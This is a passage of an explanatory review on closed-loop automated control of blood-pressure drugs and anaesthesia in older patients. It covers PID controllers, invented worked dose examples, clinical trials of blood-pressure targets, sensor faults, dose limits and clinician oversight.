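# AI control of circulation and the nervous system in older patients: how far to delegate, and where clinicians should decide

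## How a machine takes over a vital function, and what differs in old age

Some medical devices measure a function of the patient's body and adjust the treatment by themselves, which engineers call closed-loop control. A pacemaker senses the heartbeat and supplies missing beats, and an infusion system measures blood pressure and speeds up or slows down a drug. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, date the early use of closed-loop control for blood pressure to the 1970s, when specialised units let machines adjust nitroprusside, a drug that lowers dangerously high pressure. Such systems are useful mainly because they respond quickly and monitor the patient continuously. By the paper's account, a clinician who adjusts a drip by hand typically takes more than two minutes to respond to a drop in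 pressure, and has other tasks to do in the meantime.

Many of the patients are old, because heart disease, Parkinson's disease and major surgery become more common with age. Older patients respond to drugs less predictably than younger ones, and illness or sedation leaves some unable to take part in decisions about their care.

### Monitoring, advice and control

A machine can take over a task to different degrees. In monitoring, the device measures and reports, and people decide what to do. In advice, the device also proposes an action, such as a new dose, which a clinician carries out or ignores. In control, the device itself acts. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* summarises a model by Parasuraman and co-workers that divides the work more finely, into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each stage to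 a different extent. For example, a heart monitor may analyse a rhythm very well but take no action in response.

Human supervision is a separate matter. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Supervision can also be absent, meaning that nobody follows the individual actions and people learn of them only through an alarm or a later check. The word "loop" can be confusing because it has two meanings here. A closed loop runs through the patient's body, whereas a human is in or on a loop of decisions, although *Let Me Take Over* suggests that the second meaning may also come from control theory.

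"On the loop" is a broad term. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, use it for hospital software whose actions staff review afterwards, sometimes checking only some of them. That may be enough for routine telephone calls to patients, but a drug that changes blood pressure within minutes needs someone close enough to stop the pump just as quickly.

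Labels that merge delegation with supervision can mislead. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes US doctors use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides "autonomous" into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it, which is what we called advice with a human in the loop. At Level II, the software's action goes ahead unless the clinician cancels it, and the clinician must have a reasonable opportunity to do so. At Level III, the software starts the treatment and continues unless somebody intervenes. "Autonomous" can therefore describe both software that only suggests a treatment and software that is already running an infusion. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in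 clinical care, recommends stating separately what the machine does and who sets its goals, approves high-risk actions, overrides it and is accountable for it.

### The closed loop, step by step

*Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a physiologic closed-loop control device as a system of sensors, control algorithms and actuators that uses feedback from the sensors to adjust or maintain a bodily variable automatically. The actuator is the part that delivers the treatment, such as a pump, a ventilator or an electrode.

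A machine can control blood pressure by adjusting the infusion of norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels). A clinician first enters the set point, the value the machine should maintain, such as a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 70 mmHg. A sensor then measures the pressure. An arm cuff gives about one reading a minute, a finger cuff gives one per heartbeat, and a catheter in an artery gives a continuous trace. Software discards implausible readings. The controller subtracts the measured pressure from the set point, converts the difference into an infusion rate and sends that rate to the pump. The drug changes the pressure, and the next measurement starts the cycle again.

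A common way to do the conversion is the proportional-integral formula:

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ · *e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ · ∫₀ᵗ *e*(*s*) d*s*

Here *u* is the infusion rate and *e* is the error, the set point minus the measured pressure. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up the error over time, so it keeps raising the dose in a patient who responds poorly. The constants *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ determine how strongly the controller reacts to each.

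This example shows how the proportional and integral terms combine, using invented numbers for everything except the delay. A patient has been steady at the target pressure of 70 mmHg on 4 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. The error is zero, so the integral term alone supplies that rate. *K*ₚ is 0.2 micrograms a minute for each mmHg of error, and *K*ᵢ adds 0.05 for each mmHg that persists for one minute. When the pressure falls to 62, an error of 8, the proportional term immediately adds 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the pressure stays at 62 for a minute, the integral term adds 0.05 × 8 × 1 = 0.4. The pump then runs at 4 + 1.6 + 0.4 = 6.0 micrograms a minute, 50% more than before. If the pressure returned to 70 at that moment, the proportional term would be zero and the rate would drop to 4.4.

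The pressure will not be back at 70 mmHg yet, though, because a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to have an effect, according to Felippe and colleagues. After four minutes at 62 mmHg, the integral term has added 1.6 micrograms a minute and the rate stands at 7.2, although even the first increase has yet to take effect. If a patient's pressure rises by 2 mmHg for each extra microgram a minute, the additional 3.2 micrograms a minute will eventually bring it to about 68. In a patient twice as sensitive, the same increase will bring it to about 75, and the controller will have to reduce the rate.

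Many controllers have a third, derivative term, which responds to how fast the error changes and acts as a brake. The controller in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* (Sriram, Abar and colleagues, 2026) includes this term; setting its constant to zero gives the formula above. Reacting to trends can worsen control when the signal is noisy. Felippe and colleagues describe an obstetric system that chose between two vasopressors based on readings from a finger cuff. When its designers added a layer that sped up or slowed each injection according to the pressure trend, the median error rose from 9.5% to 13.1%.

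If the pump has reached its maximum rate, the error persists and the integral term keeps growing, so the controller overdoses the patient once the pressure recovers. Engineers call this integral windup and prevent it with explicit limits. Signal loss is another hazard, because a controller that keeps using the last good reading will soon be responding to an outdated pressure. Finger cuffs lose the signal when the fingers are cold, swollen or poorly supplied with blood, and vasopressors themselves narrow the vessels there. When the device detects such a fault, it should switch to a simpler fallback mode that its designers specified in advance.

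### What testing can settle in advance

This kind of controller follows fixed rules. People wrote the formula and chose the constants, and the same readings always produce the same dose. Engineers can therefore test it on thousands of simulated patients before using it on a real one. The *Journal of clinical monitoring and computing end of year summary 2018* describes a study in which Rinehart and coworkers tested a vasopressor controller on 250 simulated cases with a target pressure of 70 mmHg. The controller kept the pressure within 5 mmHg of the target 99.5% of the time when the simulated patients were stable and 88.6% of the time when they were not.

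Physical rigs come closer to clinical conditions. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, built a circuit of pumps and fluid that mimics the pressure response of bleeding pigs, and ran ten controller configurations on it from three starting pressures. Some overshot the target and some never reached it, failures that are better found on a bench than in a patient. The rig was based on data from pigs about four months old, so a controller's success on it does not show how it would perform in an 85-year-old with stiff arteries.

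A controller that works well on the bench can perform much worse in a living body. The one built by Sriram and colleagues kept the pressure in a bag of saline within 5 mmHg of target about 91% of the time. In anaesthetised pigs given norepinephrine, it did so only 56.9% of the time, and no trial settled within the range. With clevidipine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, it did so 93.8% of the time. The pigs were undergoing surgery, which confounds these results, and the animal trials were not designed for statistical comparison. Still, although the engineers knew the controller's entire rule beforehand, they could not know how the animals would respond.

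A learned policy is a rule derived from data, and it is not necessarily still changing when it is used. Two of the controllers that Lopez and colleagues built show how similar learned and hand-written rules can be. One uses five if-then rules written by hand; for instance, it raises the dose only when the pressure is below target and not already climbing. Another, of the same general type, has parameters that a neural-network method fitted to the pig data. Both were fixed by the time they reached the rig, and both went through the same tests.

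Testing becomes harder when a learned policy weighs dozens of variables at once, because nobody can read the rule or try every combination. Hospitals can run such software silently, logging its output without showing it to anyone. Poursoltan and colleagues consider this a good way to check local accuracy, including in subgroups, which could mean the very old or the frail. But it doesn't test whether patients do better once somebody acts on the output. In its guidance, the FDA makes no specific recommendations for machine-learned controllers and asks manufacturers to discuss them with the agency.

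An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes actions towards a goal. Its input may be a conversation and its output can be anything its connected tools permit, so no list of test cases comes close to covering everything it might do. Developers can still test its boundaries: which actions it can carry out, the largest dose change it can make, and whether it hands over to a clinician in rehearsed emergencies. For systems that act before anyone reviews them, Poursoltan and colleagues emphasize whether the right cases reach a human and whether errors are noticed while somebody can still correct them. Much of that evidence becomes available only after deployment.

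Any of these systems can run within limits written by people. *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* describes a trial in which the computer changed the infusion rate every seven minutes, by no more than 20% at a time without human oversight. A limit like that is easy to verify even when the system's control logic is hard to verify.

### What ageing changes for a controller

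The body controls blood pressure with its own closed loop, the baroreflex. Sensors in the aorta and the carotid arteries of the neck detect the pressure by how much the vessel wall stretches. When the pressure falls, they fire less, and the brainstem speeds up the heart, strengthens its beat and narrows the vessels until the pressure recovers. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Syncope Management* describes this as a negative feedback system with a set point, the same design as the machine's.

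Age weakens the baroreflex. Large arteries lose elastin, gain collagen and calcium, and stiffen. A stiff wall stretches less for the same change in pressure, so the sensors detect less of the change and, according to *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults*, blood pressure becomes more variable. Every stage of the response becomes slower and less effective, but the review *Haemodynamic Vulnerability* cautions against calling this a complete failure of the reflex. The loss may not show at rest, so an older patient may look stable until an anaesthetic or a bleed challenges the reflex.

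An external controller should therefore face larger disturbances and get less help from the body in correcting them. A weak reflex also offsets less of the machine's own error than a healthy one would. This is an inference from physiology, and it would take trials in older patients to show how large the effect is. The controller can't simply measure the reflex and adapt. Doctors measure baroreflex sensitivity as the change in heart rate that follows a change in blood pressure, but *The perioperative brain–heart–immune axis* lists age, irregular heart rhythms, pacemakers, beta-blockers and opioids among the factors that alter the reading, so the same value can mean different things in different patients.

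Drugs also stay in the body longer in old age. *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults* reports that the activity of the liver's main family of drug-processing enzymes falls by up to 30% in people over 70, and that the liver loses 20–40% of its mass and 40–60% of its blood flow with age. Kidney filtration declines by about 1 mL per minute for every year after 40, even without kidney disease, according to *Advanced Drug Delivery Strategies in Geriatric Patients with Polypharmacy*. Fat-soluble sedatives such as benzodiazepines stay longest, because older bodies contain proportionally more fat. Slow clearance matters because a pump can add a drug but cannot remove it. Norepinephrine wears off within minutes of stopping, so the problem is greater for sedatives and for heart medicines that people take every day.

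Scaling every dose down by a fixed fraction is too simple an adjustment for older patients. *Personalized Geriatric Pharmacotherapy* describes receptors that become more sensitive with age in some systems and less sensitive in others, and differences between individuals also widen. In the worked example above, one patient was twice as sensitive as the other, so constants set for their average would suit neither.

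Older patients also tend to have several diseases and take several drugs, which affect the control loop. A beta-blocker limits the heart rate and so suppresses part of the baroreflex. Deeper anaesthesia lowers blood pressure, so a machine that controls anaesthesia and another that controls blood pressure can each end up correcting for the other's changes.

Frailty is reduced reserve across several bodily systems, so that a small stress causes a large decline. It is distinct from age, since a person can be frail at 65 or robust at 85. *Frailty, Inflammaging, and Polypharmacy as Interacting Determinants of Falls in Older Women* argues that frailty may amplify the effects of drugs, because a body with little reserve cannot compensate for a disturbance in blood pressure, alertness or balance. Errors also become more dangerous. *Development and validation of a predictive model for PACU hypotension*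 describes the vital organs of older patients as less tolerant of low blood pressure and cites postoperative mortality 4.4 times that of young and middle-aged patients. That ratio reflects all the differences between old and young surgical patients, so it is weak evidence about low blood pressure itself, but it does show how little room older patients have for an additional mistake.

### What the set point leaves out

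Geriatricians organise their assessments around five headings, the "5Ms". Mind covers memory, mood and delirium (an acute, fluctuating disturbance of attention that is common in older hospital patients). Mobility covers walking and falls. Medications covers what the patient takes and whether it still helps. Multicomplexity covers several illnesses in combination with the patient's living circumstances, and "matters most" covers the patient's own goals. A controller that holds blood pressure at 70 mmHg measures none of these. A heart drug may bring a reading to target but leave the patient too dizzy to walk to the bathroom, and whether that is a good result depends on the patient's goals.

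In *The geriatric 5Ms, artificial intelligence, and Hannah Arendt's critique*, Moreira, Pain and Aprahamian (2025) argue that software can support each of the 5Ms but should not replace clinical judgment in any of them. Their article is a viewpoint and does not test this claim. They also criticize medical research, including cardiology, for tending to exclude more complex older adults and for neglecting frailty and cognition. This matters for every trial of an automated system, because good average results may come from people quite unlike the patient being treated.

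Finding out what matters most to a patient requires that the patient can take part in the decision. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment choice, and it can vary between decisions and over time. Somebody with mild dementia may be able to decide about a pacemaker but not to manage a bank account, and a patient with delirium may lack capacity in the evening and regain it the next morning. Refusing a doctor's recommendation does not prove that a patient lacks capacity.

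If the patient lacks capacity, a surrogate decides. This is someone the patient appointed earlier or someone the law designates, often a close relative. The surrogate should choose as the patient would have chosen or, if nobody knows what that would have been, follow the patient's interests. With a closed loop, neither patient nor surrogate can consent to each dose, because the machine may change it every few seconds. They can decide whether to use the machine, what it should aim for, and in what circumstances someone should switch it off.

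## Automatic blood-pressure drugs, and who chooses the target

Several groups have built closed loops for norepinephrine like the one described above. The anaesthetists Maxime Cannesson, Joseph Rinehart and Alexandre Joosten tested theirs on simulated patients and pigs before a series of randomised trials in people. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (Joosten, Chirnoaga and colleagues, 2020) compared the system with manual control during abdominal surgery. Two later trials took place in intensive care. *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion* (Desebbe, Rinehart and Van der Linden, 2022) tested the system after heart surgery, and *Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) tested it after major abdominal operations.

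A catheter in an artery fed a bedside monitor, a laptop running Windows 7 read the pressure from the monitor, and the laptop set the speed of a syringe pump. The software combines a predictive module with written rules, and neither report describes any part of it as learned from patient records. In patients who had just had heart surgery, it changed the infusion rate a median of 581 times in two hours, compared with 13 changes by the nurses in the comparison group.

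The reports give the target range but no maximum dose and no rule for rejecting implausible readings, and they refer to earlier publications for details of the controller. Clinicians could override the machine whenever they thought it was managing the pressure badly. After heart surgery, they also kept a second norepinephrine line ready in another vein, which nobody needed. This was supervision on the loop, and it was unusually close because in both trials an investigator stayed in the unit with every patient the machine was treating.

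### What the trials measured

Both trials lasted two hours per patient, starting 15 minutes after arrival in intensive care. Staff kept the patients sedated. A separate decision-support device or monitor guided fluids in the same way for everyone, so the groups differed mainly in whether the machine or a nurse adjusted the norepinephrine. The table gives the machine's result first and the nurses' second. Percentages and doses are medians.

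| | After heart surgery (Desebbe and colleagues) | After abdominal surgery (Coeckelenbergh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | 20 and 17 | 26 and 27 |
| Mean age | 69 and 67 | 58 and 56 |
| Target, mmHg | 65–75 | 80–90 |
| Time in target | 95% and 66% | 80% and 42% |
| Time below target | 1.4% and 12.5% | 1% and 26% |
| Time above target | 3.2% and 20.6% (with the drug still running) | 16% and 14% |
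| Total norepinephrine | 0.38 mg and 0.38 mg | 1.1 mg and 1.2 mg |

In both trials, the machine kept blood pressure on target far better than the nurses did, with about the same amount of drug. This is good evidence that it controls pressure well, although the comparison somewhat favoured the machine. In the heart-surgery trial, each nurse looked after two or three patients, while an expert watched the machine. In the abdominal trial, Coeckelenbergh and colleagues concede that the target of 80 to 90 mmHg is quite high by routine standards and that the nurses may have been used to lower values. Even so, the nurses rarely let the pressure fall below 65 mmHg.

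Neither trial can show whether patients did better. Complications and length of stay did not differ, but a difference was unlikely with so few patients and only two hours of treatment. After heart surgery, patients treated by the machine lost less blood (805 against 1,200 mL), which Desebbe and colleagues treat as a reason for further research. Neither report lists delirium, later cognition or mobility as an outcome, or gives a frailty score.

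The trials also provide little evidence about the very old, and neither would have included an 85-year-old with dementia and a broken hip. The heart-surgery trial excluded people with severe rhythm disturbances, poor kidney function or a weak left ventricle. The abdominal trial excluded anyone unable to consent beforehand, and about three-quarters of its patients had liver transplants, which tend to be given to younger people.

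Neither trial recorded a controller failure, but the machine treated only 46 patients for a little over 90 hours in the two trials combined. With no failures in 46 patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. A hospital using such a system on a thousand patients a year would want a much tighter bound.

Later work has not yet filled these gaps. The systematic review *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* includes randomised trials that report how well the system controlled blood pressure, and treats drug dose, length of stay and adverse events as secondary outcomes. Another review, *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic stability* (2025), covers women having caesarean deliveries and concludes that more high-quality evidence is needed even for this group.

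Perceptive Medical, a company in which Rinehart, Cannesson and Joosten have ownership interests, is developing closed-loop systems for sale. According to *Perceptive Medical*, a profile published by the US medical-technology consortium MTEC, the FDA has given the company a Breakthrough Device Designation. This helps a developer deal with the agency but does not authorise sale. The profile describes preparations for premarket submissions and lists no authorisation. It also mentions a newer trial in neurological intensive care but gives no results.

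### The number the machine is told to hold

The same version of the software, 2.93, ran in both intensive care trials. It held patients at 65 to 75 mmHg in one and at 80 to 90 in the other. People chose these ranges, and the software could not determine which was better for the patients. The clinic in Lyon that ran the heart-surgery trial set its range before anyone switched the controller on. It wanted at least 65 mmHg so that enough blood reached the organs, but not much more, because higher pressure makes patients bleed into the chest after heart surgery.

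The compromise is harder in older patients. Many have lived with high blood pressure for decades, and a common argument is that their organs have adapted to it and need a higher pressure in a crisis too. But a higher target means more norepinephrine, which narrows the vessels that supply the gut and limbs and can disturb the heart's rhythm. Two large trials in older patients have compared targets directly, and people adjusted the drugs in both.

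The 65 Trial enrolled 2,600 patients aged 65 or over in 65 British intensive care units. All had low blood pressure because their blood vessels had widened, and about half had septic shock, in which an infection causes a dangerous fall in pressure. Doctors treated one group to a low target of 60 to 65 mmHg and the other as they usually would, which typically produced a pressure of about 73 mmHg. The low-target group received about a third less vasopressor. Within 90 days, 41.0% of that group had died, against 43.8% with usual care. The difference of 2.9 percentage points was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 6.8 points fewer deaths to 1.1 points more), though an analysis adjusted for the patients' condition at the start favoured the low target. Survivors' cognition and quality of life did not differ between the groups at 90 days or at a year.

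The trial undermines the assumption that older patients are safer with a higher blood pressure, but it was not designed to prove that a low target is as safe as usual care and doesn't establish that. Patients with chronic high blood pressure are commonly expected to suffer most from a low target, yet they died less often with it than with usual care (38.2% against 44.3%). This was one of several subgroup comparisons and may be a chance finding.

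*Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) reports OPTPRESS, a trial of a high target for patients with septic shock in Japan. Their median age was 78, more than half had known chronic high blood pressure, and many were at least mildly frail. Doctors in 29 hospitals aimed for a mean arterial pressure of either 80 to 85 mmHg or 65 to 70 mmHg for up to 72 hours. They added a second vasopressor, vasopressin, early to spare patients high doses of norepinephrine. The investigators planned to enrol 836 patients but stopped at 518, after an interim analysis showed that the high target was very unlikely to help and might cause harm. At 90 days, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the low-target group.

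A difference of almost 11 points is large and calls for some caution. Trials that stop early tend to overestimate effects, and the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 18.9 points. The high-target group was also slightly frailer and had fewer patients without other diseases, although adjusting for these differences barely changed the result. The mechanism is also unclear. The high-target group received more of both vasopressors, and Endo and colleagues suspect that the drugs did more harm than low pressure would have, yet deaths from blocked or inadequate blood flow were no more common in that group. No subgroup benefited from the high target, not even patients with chronic high blood pressure.

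In surgery, some evidence has favoured higher targets. *Personalised blood pressure management during major noncardiac surgery and postoperative neurocognitive disorders* (Nicklas, Bergholz and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier trial in 322 surgical patients aged 65 or over. Delirium developed in 25% of those kept at 60 to 70 mmHg and in 12% of those kept at 95 to 100. So a target far above the one that did harm in septic shock may have protected the brains of surgical patients of similar age. The right set point depends on the diagnosis as well as age, and on whether the pressure has fallen because of an anaesthetic that will wear off in hours or an infection that may last for days.

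### A faithful machine and an unfaithful nurse

Neither the 65 Trial nor OPTPRESS used a closed-loop controller. The patients in the closed-loop trials did not have septic shock, and most were not very old. The results therefore don't show that the controller harmed anyone or that it would have caused the deaths in OPTPRESS. However, a controller can keep blood pressure closer to a harmful target than a nurse can.

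In OPTPRESS, staff took a median of three hours to bring patients in the high-target group up to their target, and the difference in pressure between the two groups stayed smaller than planned. A good controller would probably have widened that difference. Whether more patients would then have died depends on what caused the harm. If the high pressure itself did, better control would have made things worse. If the drug did, the total dose matters, and in the two closed-loop trials the controller gave no more norepinephrine than nurses aiming for the same target. In that case, the danger would come from the choice of target, and tight control would add little to it.

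In OPTPRESS, 16 patients in the high-target group died without ever reaching their target, compared with five in the other group. If a patient's pressure stays below the target, a simple controller keeps raising the dose until it reaches a limit. A doctor may decide instead that the target has become unrealistic, that something other than the drug needs attention, or that it's time to speak to the family.

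The 65 Trial shows some of the reasons staff depart from a blood-pressure target they have been told to follow. Prompts on the pumps and alarms on the monitors reminded nurses to reduce the drug when the pressure rose above 65. In 153 patients, nurses did not reduce it for at least three hours. In about two-thirds of these cases, staff did not know about the trial or had more urgent work. In the rest, clinicians were worried about the patient, most often about the kidneys.

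Automation would remove the practical lapses, which is a gain, but it would also remove the deliberate departures unless somebody stepped in to make them. Turning the pump up by hand gives a nurse an occasion to ask whether the dose should go up. Once a machine adjusts the pump every 13 seconds, the hospital has to create another occasion for that question, for instance by requiring a doctor to review the target every few hours and whenever the dose passes a set level.

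### Could an algorithm choose the target too?

One objection, which has some merit, is that fixed targets are crude and software could find the right one for each patient. Nicklas and colleagues used an automatic cuff to measure the usual blood pressure of patients awaiting major surgery over a day and a night, and found averages from 71 to 131 mmHg. A target of 65 mmHg is close to normal for the patient with the lowest average, but half the normal pressure of the patient with the highest.

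They then tested whether matching the target to the patient protects the brain. Their trial randomised 328 patients aged 50 or over, with a median age of 66. In one group, anaesthetists tried to keep the pressure at or slightly above the patient's own average, within limits. In the other, they followed the routine of keeping it above 65. Between the third and seventh day after surgery, 12% of the personalised group and 14% of the routine group had delirium or did clearly worse on cognitive tests. Among those aged 65 or over, the figures were 19% and 21%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

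The trial had less power than its designers intended. They had expected cognitive problems in 35% of the routine group, and the odds ratio of 0.84 is compatible with anything from a 60% reduction in the odds to a 75% increase. They looked for delirium only from the third day, so they probably missed many cases. They also excluded people with dementia or a previous stroke, who are the most vulnerable.

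An advocate of automation could also point out that patients in the personalised group spent only 57% of the operation at or above their own average pressure, because the anaesthetists could not hold it there. Among the 22 patients who stayed there at least 80% of the time, only one had a cognitive problem. A controller might help more patients do this, but those 22 may have done better because they were healthier, which could also have made their pressure easier to keep up. Having a machine hold the personal target would test whether the benefit appears.

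*Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management* (2021) reports a trial in 38 surgical patients in which a closed-loop system, together with software that advised on fluids, reduced the time patients spent below 90% of their usual blood pressure. So a machine can hold a personal target, but the trial was too small to show whether doing so prevents harm.

Larger trials of personalised targets, with people in control, have been disappointing. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) summarises IMPROVE-multi, in which 15 German centres randomised 1,142 patients having major abdominal surgery. Each patient's target was based on their night-time pressure, on the theory that sleep resembles anaesthesia more than wakefulness does. Outcomes were no better than with a routine minimum of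 65 mmHg. An earlier randomised trial, cited by Endo and colleagues, had found less organ dysfunction with personalised targets, so the question is still open, but the larger, more recent result counts against a big effect.

Basing the target on a patient's usual pressure is also harder in septic shock than in planned surgery. Surgeons schedule many operations weeks ahead, which leaves time to record that pressure, but septic shock is an emergency. Endo and colleagues point out that doctors in an emergency often don't know what a patient's pressure was before the illness, and that many people have undiagnosed high blood pressure. An algorithm would then have to guess the patient's usual pressure to set its target.

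Even with a correct figure for a patient's usual blood pressure, software might choose the wrong target. If it based the target on usual pressure, it would set the highest targets for people with chronic high blood pressure. These patients gained nothing from a high target in OPTPRESS, and in the 65 Trial they did better, if anything, with a low one. An algorithm needs some rule for turning facts about a patient into a personal target, and the most natural rule has failed in the sickest older patients. Software could instead learn its rule from hospital records, but this would raise the problems with learned dosing policies that a later section discusses.

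None of this shows that doctors choose well. Usual care in the 65 Trial allowed clinicians to tailor the target to the patient's history, kidneys and circulation, but survival was no better than with a single low target for everyone. The case for leaving the target with a clinician therefore rests on the judgements it involves rather than on greater accuracy. Somebody has to decide which danger matters most in this patient, how much drug is acceptable to reach the target, and when the attempt has gone on long enough. For a frail patient who would not want prolonged organ support, setting a maximum vasopressor dose is a decision about the goals of care. Software could reasonably propose a starting target from the diagnosis and any earlier readings, but a doctor should still confirm it and record why.

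### A false reading

A well-chosen target does not protect the patient if the pressure measurement is wrong. The catheter that supplies the controller's readings connects to its sensor through a fluid-filled tube. A clot, air bubble or kink in that tube can damp the signal, flattening the pulse wave. Slight damping mostly cuts off the peaks and troughs and leaves the mean nearly right. In the following invented example, a kink has also lowered the measured mean.

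The patient in the earlier worked example is steady at 70 mmHg on 4 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute. Suppose the line kinks and the reading drops to 55, although the true pressure is still 70. With the same constants as before, the controller calculates an error of 15 mmHg. Its proportional term immediately adds 0.2 × 15 = 3 micrograms a minute, and its integral term adds another 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 micrograms a minute for every minute the error lasts.

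If the kinked line still follows the true pressure but reads 15 mmHg too low, the loop will settle at the wrong pressure. The drug raises the true pressure and the reading together, and the controller stops increasing the dose once the reading is back at 70, when the true pressure is 85. In a patient whose pressure rises by 2 mmHg for each extra microgram a minute, the pump will then be running at 11.5 micrograms a minute, almost three times the original rate. The monitor shows 70 and no pressure alarm sounds, although the patient is at the upper end of the target range that did harm in OPTPRESS.

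If a clot has cut off the signal, so that the reading stays at 55 whatever the patient's pressure does, the loop never settles:

| Minutes after the fault | Displayed pressure | Infusion rate, micrograms a minute | True pressure once that rate takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 7.0 | 76 |
| 4 | 55 | 10.0 | 82 |
| 10 | 55 | 14.5 | 91 |
| 30 | 55 | 29.5 | 121 |

The last column assumes that each extra microgram has the same effect, which would not hold exactly at high doses. In a patient twice as sensitive to the drug, every rise would be twice as large, and a weak baroreflex would do little to limit it.

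A low-pressure alarm would sound here, but it would mislead staff. A nurse who sees 55 on the screen may well approve of the pump speeding up, and might have turned it up by hand if there were no controller. Human supervision stops this fault only if the person checks something other than the reading the controller uses.

The shape of the signal offers the earliest chance to catch a damped trace, because damping shrinks the pulse pressure, the gap between the highest and lowest pressure in each beat. When Nicklas and colleagues processed their patients' cuff readings from before surgery, they discarded any with a pulse pressure below 20 mmHg as artefacts, and a controller could apply a similar test to every beat. A fixed threshold would miss some faults in older people, because stiff arteries widen the pulse pressure. A fall from 80 to 35 mmHg would pass the test despite a loss of more than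 half the pulse pressure, so the software should also compare each reading with the patient's own recent values. A failing heart can also narrow the pulse pressure, so when a reading fails the test, the controller should alert a clinician rather than assume that the patient is fine.

An independent measurement resolves most such doubts. The controller could take an arm-cuff reading before raising the dose above, say, one and a half times its recent level. In this example, the cuff would show about 70 while the catheter showed 55. The controller should then stop raising the dose and alert the nurse, who can flush the line and see from the response whether it is damped.

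Limits on the dose work even when nobody has identified the fault. With a ceiling of 8 micrograms a minute, the pump in the example would reach the ceiling in under a minute and a half, and the true pressure could not go above about 78. Limiting the speed of change also helps. The weaning trial mentioned earlier allowed changes of no more than 20% every seven minutes. Under that rule, the rate after 28 minutes would be 8.3 micrograms a minute instead of 28. But the rule would also slow the rescue when the pressure really has collapsed, so a hospital might let the machine make small changes freely and require a person to approve anything beyond the limit.

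An alarm on the drug dose can catch problems that a normal pressure reading hides. Desebbe and colleagues warn that a steady, rapid rise in the drug requirement can signal bleeding, a failing heart or widening blood vessels, and that staff may overlook it because the machine keeps the pressure normal. The alarm would also reveal the kinked line, where the pressure reads 70 despite a threefold increase in norepinephrine. It can't identify the cause, but it brings someone to the bedside to examine both the patient and the tubing.

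The fallback mode needs as much thought as the alarms. Switching the pump off would be dangerous because the blood pressure of a patient who depends on norepinephrine could fall within minutes. Keeping the pump at its current rate would continue any excess dose the fault had already caused. It is safer for the system to return to the last rate used before the signal became suspect (here, 4 micrograms a minute), take a cuff reading, and sound an alarm until a nurse or doctor takes over the infusion.

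## Automated anaesthesia in patients over 60

Unlike the closed-loop blood-pressure trials in intensive care, an earlier trial by some of the same anaesthetists followed patients' memory and thinking. In *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020) randomised 90 patients aged 60 or over at Erasme Hospital in Brussels to manual care or to a system of three separate controllers. These took over three of the anaesthetist's routine tasks: keeping the patient at the right depth of unconsciousness, replacing fluid and running the ventilator. They hoped that steadier control would spare patients the trouble with memory and concentration that some older people have for weeks or months after an operation. Doctors distinguish this decline from delirium, which usually begins within days of surgery.

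### Three controllers at one operating table

The depth controller relied on the bispectral index, which a commercial monitor calculates from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the forehead. The index is close to 100 in a fully awake person and 0 when the EEG is flat. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 and regard anything below 40 as too deep. In very deep anaesthesia, the EEG alternates between bursts of activity and flat stretches, a pattern called burst suppression.

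The controller compared the index with its set point and adjusted two drugs using a proportional-integral-derivative formula, the type described earlier. Propofol keeps the patient unconscious, and remifentanil, a short-acting opioid, reduces the response to pain. The designers assumed that changes in the index during surgery come from changes in painful stimulation, so the controller changed only the remifentanil when the index strayed a little from the set point, and both drugs when it strayed further.

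The controller chose a target concentration for each drug, and software calculated the infusion rate from a model of how the body distributes and clears the drug. The designers limited the targets to between 0.5 and 3 micrograms per millilitre for propofol and between 3 and 8 nanograms per millilitre for remifentanil. These limits prevented a false reading from switching off the anaesthetic or raising it indefinitely. But the concentrations are calculated rather than measured, so in a frail patient who clears propofol unusually slowly, the true level could exceed the upper limit without anyone knowing.

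The fluid controller relied on pressure readings from a catheter in an artery at the wrist. A monitor used the pressure wave to estimate stroke volume, the amount of blood the heart pumps with each beat, and how much it varied as the ventilator inflated the lungs. Large variation suggests that more fluid would help the heart pump more blood. The controller predicted the effect of a 100 mL dose, gave it over about six minutes, and used the actual response to correct its next prediction. It could give at most 33 mL of starch solution per kilogram of body weight in 24 hours, or about 2.5 litres for someone of 76 kg, the group's median weight. Beyond that, it had to use a salt solution.

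The ventilator adjusted the rate and size of the breaths to keep exhaled carbon dioxide between 32 and 38 mmHg. Each breath had to stay between 6 and 8 mL per kilogram of the patient's predicted weight.

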